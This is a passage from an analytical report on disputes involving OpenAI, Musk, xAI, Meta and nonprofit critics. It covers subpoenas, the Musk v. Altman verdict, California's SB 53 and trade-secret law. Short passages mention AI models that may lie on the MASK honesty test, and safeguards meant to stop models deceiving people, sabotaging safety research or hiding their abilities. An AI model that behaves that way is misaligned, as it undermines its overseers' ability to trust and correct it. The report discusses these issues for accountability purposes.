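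Meta also asked Bonta to examine OpenAI's past conduct as a nonprofit, and supported Musk and Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director, as representatives of the public interest in Musk's lawsuit against the company. OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, replied that under any restructuring the nonprofit would continue to exist and receive full value for its stake, according to Engadget's *Now Meta is trying to stop OpenAI’s for-profit conversion too*.

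Meta competes with OpenAI and would benefit if OpenAI found it harder to raise money. But Bonta did not have to trust Meta, because Meta's argument rested on OpenAI's legal structure, which his office was already examining for itself. The Markup's *California Is Investigating OpenAI’s Conversion To a For-Profit Company* reports that one of Bonta's deputies wrote to OpenAI on 6 December, six days before Meta's letter. He quoted OpenAI's articles of incorporation, under which its assets are "irrevocably dedicated to its charitable purpose", and asked how OpenAI planned to transfer them. Public Citizen, a consumer group with no AI product to sell, had been asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to investigate since Altman was fired in 2023.

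Meta's letter seems to have added little except a large company's influence. Bonta later reached an agreement with OpenAI that allowed it to restructure in the autumn of 2025.

OpenAI's own letter went to Bonta and to Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, on the day the New Yorker article appeared. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, asked them to investigate "improper and anti-competitive behavior" by Musk, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026) reported. Jury selection in Musk's lawsuit was three weeks away. OpenAI had already used subpoenas in that lawsuit to look for links between Musk and its critics. (American law gives such letters to officials broad protection, even when a competitor has selfish reasons for sending them.)

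Kwon listed Musk's attempts to gain control of OpenAI, including a proposed merger with Tesla and a takeover bid for the nonprofit's assets. He then turned to the New Yorker's report, and *OpenAI asks AG to investigate Elon Musk's 'anti-competitive' behavior ahead of trial*, by Russell, quotes his claim that Musk was "directing the circulation of false and wholly unfounded allegations in the press". The claim goes somewhat further than the passage Gizmodo quotes, which ties the intermediaries to Musk and says he paid at least one of them, but does not establish that he directed them.

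OpenAI's case against Mark Zuckerberg was much weaker. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, described a coordinated effort by two of the richest people in the world. The best public evidence of contact between them is a 2025 text exchange, which Gizmodo recounts. Musk asked whether Zuckerberg was open to bidding for OpenAI's intellectual property with him and some others, and Zuckerberg suggested that they talk by phone. The texts show that Musk proposed a joint bid, but not that Zuckerberg agreed to one or that Meta had anything to do with the dossiers. Meta did support Musk's lawsuit, but in a public letter.

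Spokespeople for Musk and Meta did not immediately respond when Russell asked for comment. Bonta's office said it was reviewing OpenAI's letter and would not comment further. The outcome of that review is unclear.

### What the court decided in *Musk v. Altman*

Musk brought his federal lawsuit in August 2024, a year after he founded xAI. He had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years. He accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of breaching a charitable trust and enriching themselves unjustly by turning a charity into a business. He wanted Altman removed, the restructuring undone, and more than $130 billion in damages paid to OpenAI's charitable arm. OpenAI replied that nobody had promised to keep it a nonprofit forever, that Musk knew this, and that he had sued because he could not control the company, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon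 Musk* (2026).

The statute of limitations, which sets a deadline for suing, decided the case. A plaintiff had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits*. Counted back from August 2024, the cut-off dates were August 2021 for the first claim and August 2022 for the second. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* gives a cut-off of November 2021 for a third claim. Musk argued that he did not understand the full extent of OpenAI's transformation until 2023.

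On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial and about two hours of deliberation, nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, so Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers was free to disagree with it, but she adopted it as the court's own finding and dismissed the claims. The court found that Musk knew, or reasonably should have known, about OpenAI's shift towards profit years before he sued, according to International Business Times' *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat*.

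Neither the jury nor the judge decided whether OpenAI had broken a promise or misused charitable assets, but both sides claimed more than the verdict established. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, said it confirmed that the lawsuit was "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor". That may be a fair description, but the finding that Musk missed the deadline to sue does not show what his motives were. Musk wrote that Altman and Brockman had undoubtedly enriched themselves "by stealing a charity" and that the only question was when, although the court had not found that they stole anything.

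Some of the evidence about Musk's motives was also relevant to the deadline. In 2018 he proposed taking a majority stake in a for-profit subsidiary of OpenAI or folding the organisation into Tesla. OpenAI cited these proposals to show that he wanted control. They also make it harder to believe that OpenAI's commercial turn surprised him five years later.

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The appeal that International Business Times described as under way there that summer is from a different case, in which xAI accuses OpenAI of stealing trade secrets.

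Although the lawsuit failed, it produced useful evidence. Brockman revealed that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who had fired Altman and then lost their own seats, testified about why they fired him. On 6 May, during the trial, a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic organisations asked Bonta to revisit his agreement with OpenAI in light of the new evidence. Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026) describes this evidence as showing that OpenAI had abandoned its charitable mission. That is the interpretation of a coalition that had opposed the terms of the deal. But the coalition could use sworn testimony without relying on Musk's word, and few nonprofits could have paid for a trial to obtain it.

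### How weak claims help the accused

Farrow said that thin claims "trumped up by rivals" had obscured the real criticism of Altman. OpenAI's letter is a good example. Kwon complained of unfounded "allegations in the press" on a day when the press was full of allegations about Altman, many of them from OpenAI's own former leaders. In the sentence Russell quotes, Kwon does not distinguish the allegations he considers unfounded from the rest. A reader who had not seen the New Yorker article could easily conclude that Musk was behind the whole story.

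Suppose a reader has heard that an executive misled his board. She thinks there is a 50% chance that a single hostile campaign is behind everything people say about him. She gives the claim about the board a 10% chance of being true if there is such a campaign and a 70% chance if there isn't, which makes 40% overall. She then learns that a competitor has been spreading false stories about his private life, and becomes 90% sure that there is a single campaign. Her belief that he misled his board drops to 16%, although she has learned nothing new about his dealings with the board.

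She wrongly assumed that all the accusations had a common source. If she knew that the company's chief scientist had made the claim about the board in memos years earlier, the news about the competitor should hardly affect her estimate. The accused executive has no reason to point this out, because he benefits when people hear the weakest allegation first and judge the others by it.

It is much less clear how many people OpenAI persuaded in this way. Several officials continued to pursue the company on other grounds. On 12 May Montana's attorney general and nine colleagues asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates share sales, to vet OpenAI's filings carefully. They were concerned about reported overlaps between Altman's personal investments and companies that did business with OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Government's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s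 Public Offering* (2026). In June Fortune (2026) reported that several states had subpoenaed OpenAI about the safety of ChatGPT's users, and that OpenAI promised to respond constructively. *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026), a discussion of the investigation for the legal site Lawfare, concentrated on possible fraud, safety problems and national security rather than the dossiers.

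The dossiers did cause other harm. Farrow and Marantz had a serious story about how a leading AI company is governed, but had to spend months on rumours. If they had left the rumours out of the article, these would have kept circulating unanswered among officials and investors. Reporting who was spreading them helped correct the record about Altman's private life, and also gave OpenAI something to cite against Musk.

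Musk's intermediaries may have done the most harm to future insiders. It is fairly hard to claim that Musk inspired Sutskever's memos, because Sutskever wrote them in 2023 for OpenAI's board. But an OpenAI engineer who took a similar complaint to a regulator today would probably first have to explain that she does not work for Musk.

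## OpenAI's subpoenas and the claim that its critics work for rivals

OpenAI suspected that Musk was paying its nonprofit critics months before The New Yorker reported that he had paid at least one of the people circulating dossiers about Altman. In 2025 it used his lawsuit to try to find out, sending the critics subpoenas, which are legal demands for evidence. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) reports that at least seven groups said they had received one: the Midas Project, Encode, Ekō, the Future of Life Institute, the San Francisco Foundation, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, and the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity. OpenAI was then waiting for two state attorneys general to decide on its restructuring, which these groups had criticised.

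### What OpenAI demanded

Tyler Johnston is the founder and only employee of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies. On 19 August a process server came to his door in Oklahoma with two 15-page subpoenas from OpenAI, one for the group and one for him personally. Johnston was away, so he received them by e-mail. *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025) reports that a sheriff's deputy also served Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, that month as he and his wife were sitting down to dinner. Encode had three full-time staff and was campaigning for SB 53, a California bill on safety frameworks that had not yet passed.

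In *OpenAI #15*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), a severe critic of the subpoenas, reproduced all nine requests to Encode. Five concerned ties to Musk or his associates, and some of these also covered Meta, Mark Zuckerberg and the Future of Life Institute. A sixth concerned bids to buy OpenAI. In the other three, which went much further, OpenAI asked for the name of every donor to Encode, with amounts and dates, and everything Encode had about SB 53 or about OpenAI's governance or structure. OpenAI's demands to Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology reportedly covered two other California bills.

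A complete answer would have revealed donors and could also have exposed insiders who had talked to Johnston in confidence. The Midas Project had co-published *The OpenAI Files*, a 50-page report that drew on confidential conversations with former OpenAI employees. Johnston said that OpenAI was in effect asking him to list every journalist, congressional office and former employee he had spoken to about the restructuring.

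### The reasons OpenAI gave

Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gets Conspiracy-Brained, Subpoenas Nonprofits* reports that an OpenAI representative, on a call with nonprofits that opposed the restructuring, suggested that they were "funded by our competitors" and asked them to reveal themselves. The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* reports a more careful version from Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, who said the company wanted to know who funded the groups and whether those backers held stakes in its competitors.

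On X in October, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, defended the subpoena to Encode. Encode had filed an amicus brief, in which someone outside a case advises the court on a legal question, and had supported some of Musk's arguments. Kwon found it odd for a safety group to side with Musk. He said Encode had not fully disclosed its funding, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the group was working with anyone with a competing commercial interest. He called the subpoena routine and said its demand for "all" documents about SB 53 was standard language that lawyers on each side expect to narrow by negotiation.

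The subpoenas had some justification. OpenAI had filed counterclaims accusing Musk of harassing it. Michael Page, a litigator who once worked at OpenAI and later campaigned against the restructuring, accepted that the company could therefore seek relevant evidence from outsiders if its requests were narrow and well founded. Another litigator, Ray Seilie, pointed out that OpenAI could have made Calvin answer questions under oath for a full day. He thought that asking only for documents suggested a sincere search for a link to Musk.

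But the brief could explain only the subpoena to Encode. Page knew of three other recipients (the Midas Project, Ekō and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology) that had filed no amicus brief. Kwon answered that groups such as the Midas Project had run campaigns backing Musk's opposition to the restructuring, and that this raised the same questions about money. By that reasoning, any nonprofit that campaigned against the restructuring could expect a subpoena. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that it was "really hard" to see how the groups' funding was relevant to the lawsuit.

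### Answers, rulings and costs

Encode replied that Musk did not fund it and that it would not hand over any documents. Johnston said he would gladly have told OpenAI that Musk did not fund the Midas Project either, if it had asked. He added that the group's tax filing showed income of less than $75,000 for the previous year, so any money from Musk would have been a small sum. The San Francisco Foundation had told OpenAI's representatives months earlier that it had no relationship with Musk. Ekō, which campaigns against large companies, had told OpenAI before its subpoena arrived that over 70% of its money came from small online donations.

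The Future of Life Institute differs because Musk publicly gave it $10 million in 2015, before OpenAI existed. That gift does not show that he paid for the institute's criticism of OpenAI ten years later. Goldman, citing the San Francisco Standard, wrote that OpenAI had offered little evidence that Musk or other billionaire competitors were funding its critics. No further evidence seems to have emerged since.

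No court appears to have ruled on the subpoenas to the nonprofits. The closest ruling came in late August 2025, when a federal magistrate judge blocked OpenAI for the time being from gathering more evidence about Musk's $97.4 billion offer to buy it, or about any role Meta and Zuckerberg had played (Koenig, 2025, *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*). That month a judge also complained in court about the scope of OpenAI's requests. Encode sent OpenAI its objections and, according to Calvin, never heard back. In October Kwon said that the period for gathering evidence had closed and that most of OpenAI's questions remained unanswered. OpenAI apparently never asked a judge to make Encode comply.

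If OpenAI had asked for a full list of donors, the demand would have run into constitutional objections. The Knight First Amendment Institute has argued that several federal appeals courts recognise a limited privilege against such demands, and that a company can overcome this privilege only by showing a special need for the names. It made this argument in support of Media Matters, a group that had criticised X, after a lower court ordered the group to give the name and address of every donor to Musk's company X Corp.

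The subpoenas did some damage even though OpenAI got few documents. Lawyers represented Encode for free, which Calvin said saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. Johnston said that when he later tried to buy legal insurance for the Midas Project, every insurer he approached turned him down, and at least one cited the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. His account is plausible, because a lawsuit can cost an insurer money even if the insured has done nothing wrong.

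Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, publicly objected to the subpoenas "at what is possibly a risk to my whole career". He agreed that Musk was trying to harm the company, but thought OpenAI could fight him with what was already public and would lose people's trust if it even seemed to be targeting "the little guy". His view deserves more attention than those of most of OpenAI's critics on this point, because he shared the company's suspicion of Musk and had little to gain by speaking up.

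### Does agreeing with Musk make a group a front?

OpenAI inferred from what its critics said and did that they might be fronts for Musk. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence, can be used to calculate how much such evidence should change the probability that a critic is a front. The figures below are illustrative.

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 5% chance that a nonprofit opposing the restructuring is a front for Musk, then learns that it has filed a brief supporting part of his case. If a front would file such a brief 60% of the time and an independent safety group 30% of the time, the filing doubles the odds from 1:19 to 2:19, which raises the probability to about 10%.

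Kwon's surprise that a safety group would side with Musk makes sense only if independent groups rarely do. If they filed such briefs just 3% of the time, the same brief would raise the probability to about 51%. So Kwon and Calvin disagree largely about how an honest safety group would behave.

The evidence favours Calvin. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, an AI researcher, replied to Kwon that most people in the AI safety community were sceptical of the restructuring. In January 2024, weeks before Musk first sued, Public Citizen asked California's attorney general to investigate OpenAI's nonprofit status. Page said that nonprofits often file briefs in cases that affect public policy, and that Encode's brief had included information about its funding. He also noted that Delaware's attorney general had filed a brief in the same case.

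Criticism of Musk's own company should make the observer less suspicious that the Midas Project is a front for Musk. In Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the Midas Project accused xAI of breaking its promise not to deploy any model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week after making that promise, according to Gallagher, xAI released a coding model that had scored 71.9%. If an independent watchdog would publish such criticism 80% of the time and a front for Musk only 10% of the time, the observer's estimate that the group is a front should fall from 5% to under 1%.

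That is too generous to the Midas Project, however, because Gallagher was writing in 2026, after OpenAI had accused the group of working for Musk. By then, a real front would have had an obvious reason to attack xAI. If a front would do so 40% of the time after such an accusation, the probability falls only to between 2% and 3%. Calvin's remark in TIME's *Musk’s Failed OpenAI Lawsuit Underscores xAI’s Struggles* that xAI seemed not to know what to do with its data centres counts for less for the same reason, as he made it after the jury had rejected Musk's case. It was also mild enough that a front could easily have made it.

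Ekō has better evidence of this kind. Earlier in 2025, before OpenAI subpoenaed it and it had any accusation to rebut, it campaigned for Musk to lose his government job and put up a billboard in Times Square that showed him wearing a crown.

Other clues are almost worthless as evidence. The chair of the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity lives in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, LLC, and OpenAI took this as a sign of a connection to Musk. The elderly couple who own the house told the San Francisco Standard that their street used to be called Tesla Street. The name would be weak evidence even without their explanation, because someone hiding Musk's involvement would be unlikely to choose it.

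A direct answer about money would be better evidence than any of these inferences. One of OpenAI's nine requests asked only for records of contributions from Musk or his companies, and even thezvi did not object to it. If OpenAI had made only that request, it would probably have got several clear answers, and a group that lied would have taken a serious legal risk. A judge could also have had a neutral lawyer inspect the donor list without showing it to OpenAI.

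### The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, which had taken effect in January. Funding from Musk would not have made this accusation any harder to check.

The Midas Project's claim concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Altman said it was the first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's safety framework. The Midas Project argued that the framework therefore required safeguards against misalignment, meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. It said that OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them. SB 53 makes such a framework binding and forbids misleading statements about whether the developer has followed it.

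*OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it was confident it had complied, but conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous. OpenAI said it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that combined high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Its tests and its internal safety group had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex.

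Gallagher notes that Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, read the framework alongside the safety report that OpenAI published with the model and concluded that the framework was not ambiguous. Calvin came to the same conclusion. All three had criticised OpenAI over the subpoenas, but both documents are public, so readers can check the wording themselves. According to Gallagher, OpenAI acknowledges on page 29 of the safety report that its measures may not appear to meet the framework's standard.

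The timing also counts against OpenAI, because it could have amended the framework before the release but instead used the accompanying report to explain what the framework had meant. Johnston called the lapse "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 lets a company write its own plan and change it as needed.

Outsiders would find it much harder to settle whether the model really lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI admits that it has no definitive test for this and relies on substitute tests. The Midas Project countered that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led global rankings for completing tasks on its own. This is a reason for doubt, but it does not show that the newer model had crossed a threshold nobody can yet measure. An investigator would want to see the substitute test results and what the internal safety group wrote about them before the release.

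California's attorney general can seek penalties, which Gallagher puts at up to $1 million per violation. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation when Nolan asked, and it is unclear whether the office ever opened one.

### Open funding, hidden funding and shared opinions

People also accuse AI companies of using safety as a cover for commercial aims. In October 2025, a few days after Calvin went public, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's adviser on AI, wrote on X that Anthropic was pursuing regulatory capture by spreading fear. *Regulatory capture* usually means that a regulator serves the companies it oversees. Sacks complained that Anthropic was encouraging states to pass rules that would harm start-ups.

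Anthropic had endorsed SB 53 under its own name, so Sacks was making a claim about its motive rather than exposing a hidden sponsor. One test of that claim is whom the law burdens. Its main duties fall on Anthropic and the other large developers, and most start-ups are exempt, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to crush small competitors.

SB 53 may not have burdened Anthropic much. Gallagher reports that just before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate document to comply with it, which was much thinner than its existing safety policy and contained no binding safeguards. The detailed commitments stayed in the voluntary policy. A company can support a law both because it thinks the law is right and because it expects to comply with little effort.

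While legislators were still negotiating the same law, OpenAI urged Governor Gavin Newsom's office to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined an international framework such as the EU's code of practice. Calvin told Goldman that this could have exempted OpenAI from key requirements. Kwon said that OpenAI had not opposed the bill and only proposed ways to harmonise it with other standards. Here too, the text of the proposal is better evidence than either man's view of the other's motives.

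Both sides now have political money behind them. Leading the Future is a super PAC, an American political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums but must report its donors. By September 2025 it had raised more than $100 million from technology investors and AI companies to oppose regulation, according to The Decoder. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It warned of a "vast force out there that's looking to slow down AI deployment", a suspicion much like the one OpenAI had about its critics. In February 2026 Anthropic announced that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Such groups do not have to name their donors, and this gift is public because Anthropic chose to disclose it.

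A voter who sees an advertisement from either group can find out that money from the AI industry paid for it and discount it accordingly, but readers of the letter about TikTok in The Denver Post had no such chance. As far as anyone has shown, Encode and Musk only held the same opinion about OpenAI's restructuring, so there was no payment to disclose. OpenAI could have answered their arguments without knowing anything about Encode's donors.

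O'Leary's concern about investors is harder to dismiss. A philanthropist might openly fund a safety group while owning a large stake in one of OpenAI's competitors, and few readers would know about the stake. They would be right to want to know, although the stake would not prove that the donor told the group what to say. A useful check would be whether the group also criticises the company its donor invested in.

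## Trade secrets and insiders: Waymo v. Uber and xAI v. OpenAI

An engineer who shows someone the record of a skipped safety test may also be giving away a trade secret, even if her accusation is true. In Waymo v. Uber, an insider's accusation against his employer reached the employer's rival through prosecutors and a judge. In xAI v. OpenAI, xAI accused OpenAI of hiring insiders for the secrets they could bring.

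### The letter about Uber

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, sued Uber in February 2017. It claimed that an engineer, Anthony Levandowski, had downloaded more than 14,000 confidential files before leaving to start a company that Uber soon bought (UPI, 2017). But the files do not seem to have reached Uber's computers.

That May, a lawyer for Richard Jacobs sent a 37-page letter to Angela Padilla, Uber's deputy general counsel. Jacobs was a security analyst whom Uber had forced to resign. According to Fortune (2017), he said that a unit called marketplace analytics existed to acquire competitors' trade secrets, code and other intelligence. He also said that staff used Wickr, an app that deletes messages automatically, to hide their conversations. Axios' *A mysterious letter delayed the Uber-Waymo trial* (2017) noted that the letter appeared to explain why Waymo's files had not turned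 up. That is possible, but the files would also not have turned up if Uber had never had them.

Uber gave the letter to three US attorneys' offices, because Jacobs had threatened to go to federal prosecutors himself, but did not show it to Waymo or the court. Padilla testified that Uber wanted to "take the air out of his extortionist balloon", according to Dailymotion's *Judge Tells Uber Lawyer*. Prosecutors were already investigating Uber for possible corporate espionage, and on 22 November they sent the letter to William Alsup, the judge in Waymo's case. Six days later, the day before jury selection, Alsup postponed the trial so that Waymo could investigate. He said Uber had withheld evidence.

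Courthouse News wrote that the letter had "revealed" a secret team set up to steal trade secrets from Waymo and from competitors overseas. Under oath, Jacobs said he had reviewed his lawyer's letter only briefly before it went out, and he did not stand by the statement that Uber had stolen trade secrets from Waymo. He largely kept to his account of hidden messages and intelligence-gathering abroad. Jacobs claimed that a colleague, Ed Russo, had travelled to Pittsburgh to train Uber's self-driving staff to use disappearing messages, but Russo testified that he had gone to review the programme's security, as Gizmodo reported.

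By then Uber had agreed to pay Jacobs $4.5 million, partly for consulting, and his lawyer another $3 million. Alsup remarked that people do not pay that kind of money for nonsense. His suspicion is reasonable, but a company may also pay to avoid a scandal. Autoblog (2017) reported that Uber was trying to complete a major share sale that week, so it had a lot to lose from even a partly false accusation. The size of the payment is therefore poor evidence of whether any particular statement in the letter is true.

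The trial began in February 2018, and the companies settled on its fifth day, before the jury decided whether any of Waymo's secrets had reached Uber. Uber gave Waymo about 0.34% of its shares, then worth around $245 million, and promised not to use Waymo's confidential information in its vehicles. Uber's chief executive expressed regret but did not concede that Uber had received any secrets. Levandowski pleaded guilty in 2020 to stealing one trade secret, a document that tracked the weekly progress of Google's self-driving project, and President Trump later pardoned him.

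Jacobs's accusation helped Waymo, but Waymo learned of his letter from the judge, so nobody could accuse the company of soliciting a leak. Its lawyers could then question Jacobs in open court, where he withdrew the sentence that would have helped Waymo most. If he had quietly given Waymo the letter and Waymo had passed it to a reporter, that sentence might have circulated for months before anyone asked him about it.

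### What xAI alleged and what it could not show

xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025, after eight of its engineers and executives had left for OpenAI in quick succession, by its account. It accused two engineers of taking its source code. Xuechen Li allegedly uploaded the code to a personal cloud account, and Jimmy Fraiture allegedly copied it to his own device using Apple's AirDrop feature. The complaint also described a senior finance executive, without naming him, who knew about xAI's data centres and had refused to sign a certificate on leaving. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, a law firm's commentary on the case, lists what xAI claimed as trade secrets in an amended complaint that October. Besides source code and suppliers' prices, the list includes xAI's "proprietary safety tuning protocols". A developer can evidently claim that documents about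 safety are trade secrets too.

Li has denied wrongdoing. xAI is suing him separately, and the FBI searched his home and seized his devices as part of a criminal investigation. But xAI's case against OpenAI also depended on OpenAI's own conduct.

OpenAI's *Motion to Dismiss, or in the Alternative, to Strike* (2025) argued that the complaint did not establish that connection. xAI alleged that an OpenAI recruiter had sent Li a link to a cloud storage location, and that he uploaded the source code the next day. OpenAI replied that the link led to paperwork about pay and benefits, and that xAI itself said Li had put the code in his own account. If, as xAI alleged, Fraiture deleted his copy before he started at OpenAI, he could hardly have used it there. OpenAI also pointed out that xAI did not accuse the finance executive of taking anything.

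Judge Rita Lin agreed that the link was missing and dismissed the complaint in February 2026, because xAI had described what its former employees did, not what OpenAI did. She noted that two of them had allegedly taken code while talking to an OpenAI recruiter, but xAI had not said that the recruiter told them to, according to Engadget's *xAI's trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI has been dismissed*. She allowed xAI to try again. On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether they would make the defendant liable, so Lin's rulings do not establish whether Li or Fraiture took anything.

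xAI rebuilt its case around a presentation that Li allegedly gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. It claimed that OpenAI wanted to know about Grok 4, a model xAI released in July 2025, because OpenAI was behind in the training methods that Li understood. (OpenAI had earlier told the court that the presentation never took place.) On 15 June 2026 Lin dismissed the case for good. Stempel (2026), in *Judge Dismisses Musk’s xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, reported her reasoning that companies routinely ask candidates about their past work, and that such a question does not imply that OpenAI pushed Li to reveal anything confidential. Otherwise an employer might risk a lawsuit with every interview. xAI has appealed to the Ninth Circuit, according to MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

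xAI had partly undermined its own case. Early in its suit against Li, it won a temporary order that kept him from working at OpenAI until xAI had confirmed the deletion of its information. OpenAI then withdrew his job offer. Beck Reed Riden point out that this protected xAI's secrets but left it unable to argue that Li had used them at OpenAI.

OpenAI answered both dismissals with the same statement, calling the lawsuit "yet another front in Mr. Musk's ongoing campaign of harassment". In July it asked the judge to make xAI pay $1 million of its legal fees, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI*. Federal law allows this if a company brings a trade-secret claim in bad faith, which most courts take to require both that the claim had no reasonable basis and that the company had an improper motive. It is unclear whether Lin has ruled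 on the request. One weakness in the harassment argument is that a company has good reason to worry about its main competitor if it believes an engineer has taken its entire source code and finds that he has accepted a job there, even if its chief executive is hostile to that competitor. The argument is stronger against the second complaint, because by then Lin had told xAI what was missing from the first.

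If the case had continued, xAI would still have had to show that OpenAI obtained or used the code, and use is very hard to detect inside an AI model. Courts sometimes infer use from how quickly a competitor develops its technology. Beck Reed Riden describe a 2019 case in which WeRide, a self-driving car company, sued a competitor founded by its former chief executive. The competitor demonstrated advanced driving ten weeks after another former WeRide employee's last day, and WeRide's expert said that nobody could have developed the technology independently in that time. The judge found this persuasive enough to grant an injunction. AI developers reason similarly when a rival's fast release makes them suspect that it skipped tests. A fast release is a useful reason to demand records, but it proves little by itself because AI developers release new capabilities so often.

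### Accusations of destroying evidence

On 2 February 2026 OpenAI accused xAI of the "systematic and intentional destruction" of evidence. This was in a different lawsuit, in which xAI and Musk's social network X accuse Apple and OpenAI of breaking competition law. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accuses Musk’s xAI of Destroying Evidence in Court Fight* (2026), OpenAI said that xAI had told employees to use messaging tools that automatically delete conversations while it was planning to sue. OpenAI claimed that "destroying evidence was the whole point", as quoted by The Decoder.

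Seven months later, Apple made a similar accusation against OpenAI. Apple had sued OpenAI in July 2026 for allegedly using stolen secrets to speed up its hardware work (Zimmermann, 2026, *Apple sues OpenAI over 'pervasive' theft of trade secrets*). In August Apple claimed that OpenAI was destroying crucial evidence. It also claimed that others at OpenAI knew a former iPhone engineer, Chang Liu, still had unauthorised access to Apple's files (The Straits Times, 2026, *Apple says OpenAI is destroying evidence in trade secrets case*). If Apple can prove that others knew, it will have evidence of the company's own knowledge, which xAI did not have. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case.

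Neither accusation appears to have led to a finding so far. Plenty of people use disappearing messages for ordinary privacy, and xAI mentions in its complaint that OpenAI's recruiter wrote to candidates on Signal, another encrypted app. Once a company expects a lawsuit, however, it has a duty to preserve relevant records. To find out whether someone destroyed evidence, an investigator should therefore ask when the company first expected a lawsuit and whether it changed its message settings then.

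### What the law forbids

The main American statute is the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. Information is a trade secret if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because others who could profit from it do not know it and cannot easily discover it by proper means. Source code usually qualifies. A table of test results can too, since a competitor could learn from it which methods work and how capable a model is. The fact that a company skipped a test is a more doubtful case, because keeping it secret may protect the company's reputation but a competitor couldn't use it to build anything.

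A company *misappropriates* a secret if it acquires it knowing, or having reason to know, that someone obtained it by improper means. Disclosing or using the secret without consent is also misappropriation if the company knows that it came from someone who stole it or owed a duty to keep it confidential. The knowledge requirement protects an interviewer who has no idea that a candidate's slides are confidential.

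Improper means include theft, bribery and "breach or inducement of a breach of a duty to maintain secrecy". An engineer who has signed a confidentiality agreement owes such a duty. If developer B persuades her to break it and she hands over a secret document, B has acquired the document improperly, even if nobody at B ever uses it. The owner therefore does not have to prove what B did with the document, which in AI could be close to impossible. B's reason for wanting the document is no defence, so a company that solicits proof of a safety breach has induced a breach of confidence just as much as one that solicits source code.

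Inducement is hard to prove. Lin's rulings suggest that contact with a recruiter, a generous salary and suspicious timing are not enough. In its motion, OpenAI cited an earlier case in which a court found a claim too vague even though it alleged that a departing employee had repeatedly met a competitor's chief executive and conspired with him to take secrets. Beck Reed Riden suggest that xAI would have needed something like a recruiter's instruction to bring confidential material, or a job that depended on delivering it. Rippling claims to have better evidence in its case against Deel, which it accuses of planting an employee. A careful company can therefore learn a lot from job candidates with little legal risk by asking what they worked on, as long as it does not ask for what they promised to keep secret.

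B runs much less risk if it buys ordinary access to A's model and tests it. Under the statute, reverse engineering and independent discovery are not improper means, although A's terms of service may still restrict what its customers can do.

### Who may receive a secret

An employee who reports a crime may have to reveal a trade secret to do it. Under section 1833(b) of title 18 of the US Code, an individual is immune from liability under federal and state trade-secret law if she discloses the secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to an attorney, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. She may also include the secret in a court filing if she files it under seal.

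Under these conditions, a disclosure to a competitor does not qualify. An official or a lawyer can examine the document while keeping it from the market, so the owner does not lose the value of its secret, which depends on competitors not knowing it. A developer with a commercial interest in the document would also struggle to argue that the engineer shared it solely so that someone could investigate a breach.

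The statute refers to "an attorney", not the employee's own attorney, so an engineer might claim immunity for confiding in B's lawyer. That would be a bold argument, and it would protect only her, because the immunity is for individuals. It would not let B's lawyer share the document with B's engineers. The immunity also covers only trade-secret law. It does not expressly block a claim that she broke her employment contract, and it does not excuse breaking into files she had no permission to open.

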